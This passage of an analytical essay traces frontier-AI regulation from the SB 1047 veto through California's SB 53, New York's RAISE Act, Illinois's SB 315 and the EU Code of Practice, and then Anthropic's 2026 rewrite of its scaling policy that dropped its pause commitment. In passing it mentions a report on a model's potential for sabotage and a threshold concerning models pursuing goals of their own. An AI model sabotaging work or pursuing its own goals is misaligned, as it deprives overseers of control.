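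Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of SB 1047, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to California's attorney general and a state board enforcing safety protocols, it didn't say the protocols themselves were too demanding. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, a much stronger measure than anything in the bill.

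OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable if federal rules were coming. It cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the new US AI Safety Institute and several bills in Congress as evidence that they were. One of the bills it named would have given the institute congressional backing, and two others concerned research resources and education. From these descriptions, none of the three appears to limit what a company could release.

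Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of their use. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted the rules to reflect evidence about how AI was developing, and he too cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute.

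The objection about size is hard to take at face value, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main change from the vetoed bill was that SB 53 doesn't ban releasing an unreasonably risky model or require an audit. Newsom had also begun the substantive part of his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he took the threat of losing some of them seriously.

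### Should Anthropic have backed the bill?

Anthropic said it expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years, doubted that Congress would act in time, and thought SB 1047, which needed only the governor's signature, would probably do more good than harm. A lab with those beliefs should be eager to recommend signing the bill.

The best argument for its caution is that early rules can miss the real risks. Amodei returned to this point in a footnote to his June 2026 essay, drawing on the RSP. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, it may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that hardly matter and find that the list omits some of the biggest dangers. Anthropic can rewrite its own list, but legislators might take years to change one written into law. In the August letter, he had also feared that a clumsy first law would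 lead people to associate the whole effort to prevent catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules.

These worries are serious, but they apply more to the July bill than to the one Newsom received. The final version mostly let companies write their own protocols, required them to review those protocols every year, and required a state agency to update the computing threshold. Amodei himself listed as a benefit that the details of a protocol would be "up to them". The remaining danger was how officials would use their powers over audits and injunctions, which a company can argue about after a law has passed.

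Amodei's view of those powers has also changed twice. In July 2023 he wanted Congress to make models pass safety tests before deployment. In July 2024 his company asked California to limit enforcement before any harm occurred largely to whether companies were being honest, and by June 2026 he wanted government to be able to block a release. The last change is at least consistent with what he told Newsom. He said prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and he asked for them 22 months later. He forecast the timing of the danger well, but a state that waits until the danger is clear to start writing rules has to pass them while the danger grows.

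A warmer letter from Anthropic probably would not have saved the bill. Newsom named no company in his veto message, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation in Congress had sided with OpenAI and urged him to veto it. Still, the veto delayed mandatory outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, but the first American law to require them does not do so until January 2028.

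In a statement his office issued after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He gave two reasons to expect this to last: voluntary commitments are unenforceable, and Congress was paralysed.

### The federal retreat

The federal alternative soon weakened. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. OpenAI had cited that order five months earlier as a reason for California to hold back. The administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute Newsom had relied on.

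Companies then had to decide whether to ask for state rules, federal rules or neither. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. This would have removed the state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article in June, calling it far too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

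Supporters of preemption tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Illinois later enacted one of the strictest so far, but states considering new laws now risked a federal lawsuit.

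The House and the White House moved quite fast in this period to prevent regulation, whereas the labs had predicted that Washington would be slow. A lab whose theory depends on government acting later should worry more about this than about delay, because an administration that opposes rules may not come to support them.

### The states copy the format

Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), six days after the Senate vote. The company asked lawmakers to make the largest developers publish a "Secure Development Framework", which it described as similar to its own RSP and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers would also have to publish their test results when they released a model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal set no minimum levels of safety, because methods for testing models go out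 of date within months.

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt in California, closely resembles this proposal. It grew out of recommendations by experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In mid-2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. Anthropic endorsed it that September, praising its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

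New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June. The original RAISE Act would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

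Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit that only Illinois requires. The European Union had published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

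The table compares the four. Its last column shows what companies had already been doing or promising.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | In company policies first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Sent to the EU AI Office; public summary where needed | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised, but nobody outside could enforce it |
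| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Hardly; fixed deadlines go further |
| Outside audit | None in SB 53; SB 813 and AB 1405 address auditing | No | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | Yearly audit of compliance | Partly; Anthropic promised yearly outside reviews in 2024 |
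| Power to stop a model | No | No | Developer may not proceed if risk is unacceptable; the Commission can order a withdrawal under the AI Act | Only if the developer has not registered | Some companies promised to pause; official power goes further |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | No; goes further |
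| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | First policy September 2023 |

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047. New York and Illinois went back to 72 hours, a deadline Anthropic had said was more likely to distract people than to help.

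Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together created a de facto national standard. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Unless Congress overrides them, the three legislatures will have done much of what Amodei doubted Congress would do in time, but they will have enacted only the rules that companies found easiest to accept.

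### What the laws took and what they added

The states adopted the framework almost unchanged. The Illinois law requires a large developer to describe how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects its model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. RSPs cover nearly the same topics. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, and the texts support this claim.

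The state laws copied company practices, which is evidence for the race to the top. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that some companies had no framework and others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped any of them from misleading the public about their test results. California now requires large developers to have a framework and tell the truth about it. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three state laws. Its public endorsement of SB 53 makes that plausible, though Wiener and his allies had been trying to regulate frontier models before Anthropic supported any bill.

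But a developer can satisfy the law with a weak framework. Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval, so it seemed important to add "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes. The state laws impose fines for breaking a framework but do little to make a company write a demanding one. SB 1047's comparison between rival protocols might have done so, but the later bills' main duties include no equivalent.

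A company can also change its framework, though in Illinois it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic argued in July 2025 that a transparency law would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. It would, but companies can still weaken the promises in those disclosures from one version to the next. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, so its RSP, the policy that began this practice, isn't necessarily the document it must legally follow.

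The fines are small for companies of this size. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would need about 26 minutes of revenue to cover the maximum first fine in Illinois. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model that cost $1 billion to train could have reached $100 million.

Illinois did add several things that companies had not offered in this form. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the details:

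- The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.
- Every three months, unless the state agency agrees to another schedule, the developer must send it a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models in use inside the company.
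- The state will accept compliance with a federal law as a substitute only if that law is at least as strict and also requires independent audits.

Illinois's audit requirement has no analog in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Anthropic set a partial precedent in 2024 when it promised to commission an outside review of its own compliance about once a year. Under the Illinois law, the company no longer decides whether the review happens or whether anyone sees it.

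The auditor will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that permits a dangerous release. The audit is still worth having, because the alternative is to take the company's word, but it doesn't establish whether the model is safe, which is what people outside the industry most want to know.

There is also a shortage of people to carry out such audits. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its risk reports isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for such organisations to develop. Certain demand should help, since people are more likely to start auditing firms if they know they will have clients.

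California turned to the same problem in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and required them to be independent. The first version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection from lawsuits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier promoted a similar idea with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield under the name "regulatory markets", and Amodei's letter to Newsom listed private regulators as one way of making safety plans effective. Private bodies can hire experts faster than a state can, but they may compete for developers' fees by being easy to satisfy. The state therefore has to supervise them closely, which takes some of the same experts.

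### How close the law came to requiring a pause

Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's RSP in February 2026, wrote at the time that a large part of the most promising regulation was requiring companies to have "an RSP-ish policy". He didn't think anyone had come close to a law that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances. This matters a great deal to the labs' argument because voluntary policies were supposed to lead to such a law.

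One reply is that the EU already has what is in substance a conditional pause, covering development as well as release. A company that signs the Code of Practice agrees to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to take appropriate measures to reduce them, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

The reply is right about the text, but the developer writes the criteria for what counts as acceptable and is the first to judge whether its model meets them. A company that wants to continue can set lenient criteria and argue that its model passes. The code therefore has the same gap as the first RSP, with the large difference that the Commission can disagree and order changes. Nobody will know how much the code requires until the Commission first rejects a company's judgement.

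The code is also optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act and persuade the Commission that it has done so by other means.

California provides a second and in some ways better counterexample. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for ordinary work inside the company, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both houses passed the bill, but the governor did not sign it. New York's legislature then also passed a ban on deployment, which the governor had removed. It is hard to call these attempts "not close". Neither ban would have stopped a company from training a more dangerous model, so Karnofsky could fairly answer that they were not full pauses.

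He is mostly right about specific safeguards. None of the American laws specifies how well a model must resist misuse or which attackers a company's security must defeat. The EU code comes closer by calling for protection against at least insiders and non-state attackers. Anthropic had already reached about that level in May 2025, so the code made an existing practice a duty without requiring much more.

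Karnofsky understates how far legislators were willing to go. In both American cases, the legislature voted for a ban on risky releases and the governor prevented it after companies had lobbied against the bill. This suggests that the industry was partly responsible for the lack of political will.

### Political spending

As the industry has grown, it has had much more money to spend on politics. Anthropic spent about $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and OpenAI about $1.8 million. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million that year.

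Election spending is larger and divides the industry more clearly. The biggest group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national policy over state laws and opposes candidates it considers too eager to regulate. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for its own political groups, which work mainly in state elections.

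In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards and is run by two former members of Congress, one from each party. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals but gave no figure.

On these announced sums, companies and investors who want lighter or exclusively federal rules outspend Anthropic by more than nine to one. The ratio is rough because some of the $125 million consisted of pledges, Public First Action has other donors, and a super PAC that wants a national standard doesn't necessarily oppose all regulation. But only very large errors would change which side spends more.

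Anthropic can reasonably cite the $20 million it gave as a reason for having entered the race. A small research institute couldn't have given that much, and without it the imbalance would be worse. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would have had their own reasons to fight state regulation even if Anthropic had never existed.

The same defence works less well for OpenAI, which also began as a safety-focused lab. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, a larger gift than Anthropic's, and much of his wealth comes from the company he co-founded. Successful safety-focused labs create fortunes as well as safety research, and their founders can't control what the people who hold those fortunes, including Anthropic's shareholders, will later want from government.

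The effect of the campaign spending is hard to show. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws while the spending grew, and Congress refused to block them. But Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Legislators elsewhere will have noticed, and some may now propose a weaker bill or none at all. Campaign spending records won't show those decisions.

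## February 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026, the month it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, Anthropic rewrote the safety policy it had hoped lawmakers would copy. The third version of this responsible scaling policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed those words and the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

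Anthropic reported that its practices had spread to rivals and into law, but that the government help it had counted on had not come. It continued developing AI despite this, under revised terms.

### What had worked and what had not

Anthropic reported that the RSP had pushed staff to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that the ASL-3 protections of May 2025 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the business. It also said that rivals had copied the framework, some had built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and lawmakers had started to require such frameworks.

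All of these successes required fairly little sacrifice from the companies. Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, its rivals could write a framework without slowing down, and legislators mostly required what the largest companies already did. The successes are good evidence that a careful lab can spread practices that require little sacrifice, but much weaker evidence about more demanding practices, such as stopping development.

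The parts of the plan that depended on persuading other people failed. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to create agreement about risk, but it found only "some of this effect". Because it was unsure whether its own models had crossed the thresholds, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act. Discussion of AI safety had not yet gained real traction in Washington. Anthropic still thought effective government engagement was necessary and achievable, but now called it a long-term project.

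Karnofsky's forecast is partly excusable. When he helped design RSPs in 2023, the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Leading researchers had begun to warn publicly about catastrophe a few months earlier, and a British summit and an American executive order on AI were about to follow. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a very different 2026. But the plan depended on governments becoming more willing to regulate, and that expectation was based on a few months of unusual enthusiasm.

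### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because of a combination of ambiguous evidence about risk, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards at the higher levels that a company would find very hard to achieve alone. Each of these problems makes the others worse. A government willing to regulate could act despite the ambiguity, as drug regulators do, and clear evidence might persuade even a reluctant one. If the company could build the safeguards by itself, it would not need to wait for clear evidence or a willing government.

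Its example of a safeguard beyond one company's reach was SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, which calls for protection against top state hackers. RAND considers this currently impossible. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years the company's models would cross thresholds at which people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

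The example proves less than it seems to, because SL5 is one level above what Anthropic recommends. Even for AI that can automate the work of large research teams, the company advises the industry to adopt security roughly in line with SL4. Williams and Freund, who analysed the new policy for GovAI, describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries and note that it had been the next security standard in the old RSP. Anthropic may be right that SL4 is also too much for one company, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't establish that. For SL4, the question is probably how much speed and revenue a company would have to give up, and Karnofsky says openly that he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain".

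Binding rules would also make it easier for labs to secure their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reasons that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would have to protect their model weights only from attackers outside the regime, not from one another. Each lab therefore has to spend more on security when governments do less.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the still-undefined higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The old rules also created what Williams and Freund describe as a perverse incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for very costly safeguards or stopping work, a company has a strong reason not to declare it.

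Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Anthropic abolished the threshold when it rewrote the policy on 24 February.

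Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and wished it had come much faster, which counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that Anthropic removed a limit because it was about to exceed it. He also denies that the company made the change because its current models were very dangerous, which he doesn't think they were. But he does not deny that approaching thresholds were part of the problem. He says the old rules were distorting the company's assessment of its own models, and he expected its risk reports to be more honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a penalty he considered unreasonable.

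If he is right, the old policy had a flaw that any law based on it would share. If a law requires a developer to stop when it finds danger, and also relies on the developer to check for that danger, the developer has an incentive not to look too hard. The usual remedy is to have an outside party do the checking.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. One case is a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make and use a biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced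 attackers are unlikely to get reliable help from the model or to cause a catastrophe by stealing it. ASL-3 was not built to stop states that target the company, so by Anthropic's own standards there could be a large gap between its promise and its recommendation.

The new policy didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. Williams and Freund locate the change in the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out the conditions, which Anthropic calls "necessarily high-level and limited":

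| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can |
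| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row, which the appendix does not state, is the situation the labs have always said they fear. It is also the most likely, because a company rarely has strong evidence about what its competitors are training in secret, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to judge. In 2024 it took on the burden of proof by treating a model as dangerous unless staff could show otherwise. Its promises about rivals reverse that burden, so Anthropic may continue when it is in doubt.

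The promise to delay when in the lead is closest to the old commitment, but the size of the lead limits the delay. If the closest rival is six months behind, Anthropic would delay for six months at most, and probably less, because the promise lapses once the lead is no longer significant. Karnofsky thought that reaching the old security standard might take a pause of years. The promise also covers only "highly capable" models, which at first meant those that could make AI progress twice as fast as it had been from 2018 to 2024. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons.

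To make up for the lost commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report would cover its public models, and internal ones that posed significant extra risks, and explain whether it thought the benefits justified the dangers. In 2023 the company had refused to excuse a catastrophic risk on the grounds that other companies' models posed one too. It now allows that argument, provided it compares itself with its competitors, explains the benefits of going ahead and lists what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

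These conditions would make a reckless decision more visible but wouldn't prevent it. Anthropic would write the report, decide what to remove from the public version and choose the reviewers. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and omitted so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". They still consider the reports real progress, because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it decided to proceed, and because a model can be dangerous inside a company before the public sees it.

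The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and a January 2027 deadline, and completed it on 6 October. That month Anthropic (2026) also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, saying that this security mattered more as it built its own.

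An early finish is some evidence that publishing goals helps the company get work done, though the company both set the goal and judged the result. The greater change is in how it chooses its goals. Under the old policy, the company started from a danger and worked out what would keep the risk low. Karnofsky wanted goals that were ambitious but achievable, because he had seen staff work hard towards jailbreak protections they could build and get confused by security standards they could not meet. That is sensible management, but the company could meet every such goal and still leave the risk high.

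### Later versions and other labs

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. According to Anthropic, the April update made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought it should. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes a little further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Outsiders couldn't tell if Anthropic broke a promise to consider something, so this adds little beyond a statement of intent.

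Oversight improved somewhat. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. That partly answers the complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself, though the trust doesn't have to request a review. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The rest see a version with minimal redactions.

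The threshold for a highly capable model changed too. By version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, and doubled progress would make it about 81 times more effective. In 2024, replacing one entry-level researcher would have been enough to cross the company's first threshold for AI research. The stricter test may describe the danger better, but it leaves less time between crossing the threshold and losing control of the pace of AI progress.

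Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without some input from regulators. Williams and Freund worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on the RSP would now weaken their own promises to pause without also adopting the Risk Reports and Roadmap that were supposed to compensate.

### Would a pause by one lab have helped?

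Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it wanted to be ready.

Karnofsky adds that a pause would probably fail as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist if it paused and warned of the danger, while its competitors would be encouraged and find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought a regulated slowdown was more likely if the other companies did not expect to win without one. The leading company can propose a slowdown most credibly, because nobody can accuse it of doing so to avoid losing.

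Williams and Freund think a pause might have worked better than that. A company that gives up revenue sends a credible signal that it believes its own warnings, and this could have prompted others to deal with the collective problem. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release anyway won't get the same reaction. Both sides are predicting how others would respond to a step no frontier lab had tried on that scale.

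Karnofsky's strongest point is that if a developer promises to pause as soon as it believes its model is dangerous, it will probably pause well before it can convince anyone else, as Anthropic's long uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 suggests. It would then give up its lead when the evidence of danger is weakest. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, and has written a private document about when one would make sense. But a private document can't reassure competitors or help governments prepare, which were two of the reasons for making the conditions public.

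One problem with the argument about proposing a draw is that a lab that must lead before it can ask for a slowdown has to keep racing until it asks. Amodei acknowledged this in November 2026, when he wrote that the race to the top works better from the front but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. The blogger thezvi focused on that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a lab can pull others towards safer practices without leading, it has less excuse for speeding up the race in order to stay ahead.

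Another objection is that a company is cautious only while it acts cautiously. If a careful developer speeds up to match a reckless one that is moving as fast as it can, then on this view there are now two reckless developers. This objection challenges the central assumption of the bet, which is that a safety-focused lab makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.

Anthropic can reply that it kept all of its own safeguards, and that keeping pace with a rival doesn't mean copying the rival's. Whether this is enough depends on how much extra precautions reduce the risk. Karnofsky thinks each small improvement lowers the danger a little. If he is right, a lab that is somewhat more careful than its rivals is worth having even if it moves at full speed. But if advanced AI is safe only with far better precautions than anyone plans to take, such a lab mostly makes AI development faster.

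Karnofsky also denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. That weakens the case for a pause, but it also means that one of Anthropic's new promises is unlikely to take effect. The company will delay to match its competitors' safety only if all the relevant ones can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and companies like those he describes are unlikely to try.

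### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, but thanks it for saying so in advance. He quotes a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the company's commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP would hold them to their commitments when they were tempted to break them. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

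Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. He adds that he always thought RSPs depended on turning into regulation, and that people should put less faith in them because he now considers that extremely unlikely. Describing the lines is different from promising to keep them, but few listeners would have drawn that distinction at the time. A person who asks when a company will stop wants to know what it will do, and the answer is of little use if the company can change the conditions as it approaches them.

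Karnofsky regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He had expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important decisions because of the policy. Critics answer that people chose careers partly because of the RSP. Both could be right, since promises made in conversation leave few records. thezvi sees a pattern, because many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later did so and, in his view, had not corrected them.

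The best defence of Anthropic's decision is that its commitment to pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever really pause. But the old escape clause applied only once a careless rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. As thezvi points out, the company is now willing to reach a threshold first, which is a larger exemption than the old clause gave it.

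The rewrite could still help the case for regulation. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers will conclude from it that companies won't adopt the most demanding safeguards on their own and that the matter can't be left to companies, and he agrees with both conclusions. A safety-focused lab withdrawing its central promise because of competition is strong evidence for binding rules. One critic wished only that Karnofsky had given the second conclusion more than a single sentence deep in a long post.

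By moving its most ambitious safeguards from commitments to recommendations, Anthropic makes them harder to legislate, because legislators prefer to require what companies already do and the safeguards now look less like existing practice. Karnofsky could fairly reply that no company was meeting those standards under the old policy either. A future government could also enforce the recommendations, which describe a system like drug approval in which someone outside the company judges the developer's case for safety.

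### Who creates the political will

Anthropic lists the political climate among the pressures that forced it to drop the commitment, and treats that climate as outside its control. Critics object that the labs help create it. If the people building a technology tell the public that stopping is unrealistic, politicians are unlikely to propose it, and the labs can then cite the politicians' silence as proof that stopping is unrealistic. One critic wanted Amodei to apologise for narrowing the range of acceptable policies and to announce that a pause was possible and desirable. Nine months later Amodei still rejected a pause, although by then he wanted AI development to slow down.

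Karnofsky draws the opposite lesson from the same years. He has seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, and noticeably more for laws built around company safety policies. He thinks weak political will is an even stronger argument against demanding a pause than against the RSPs. His critics reply that they never expected much support by this date. One of them said the current level was close to his own median forecast from 2023, or perhaps slightly above it.

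The objection that labs shape political will is strongest for California and New York, where legislators voted to ban risky releases, going further than the companies wanted, and their governors stopped the bans. The objection is weaker for the federal government after January 2025, because President Trump opposed such rules for his own reasons and a sterner public message from one company would probably not have changed his mind.

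By the start of April, Anthropic had been through a confrontation with the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now known, in which thezvi credits the company with standing up for what it believed in. A government can evidently use its power against a developer without setting a safety standard for the developer's models.

Williams and Freund accepted Anthropic's diagnosis. They argued that if no company can realistically be careful alone, only strong regulation will solve the problem, and a company that believes this should lobby for it harder than anyone. They judged that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for, while allowing for the difficult climate. Anthropic could point to the $20 million it had just given to supporters of AI safeguards, and to its Roadmap goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed policies that would become stricter as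 the risks grew.

The wording of the RSP supports the criticism, however. Under the second version, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it had to "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic now calls regulation necessary, but the third version requires it to describe in a Risk Report whatever steps it took to encourage regulation, with no minimum. Anthropic does say in the policy that it will strive to advance its recommendations through policy advocacy. The policy let Anthropic's leaders decide how hard to push, and in February 2026 they had not yet asked Congress to give the government the power to block a dangerous model.

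## June to mid-September 2026: Labs ask for binding rules and a slower pace

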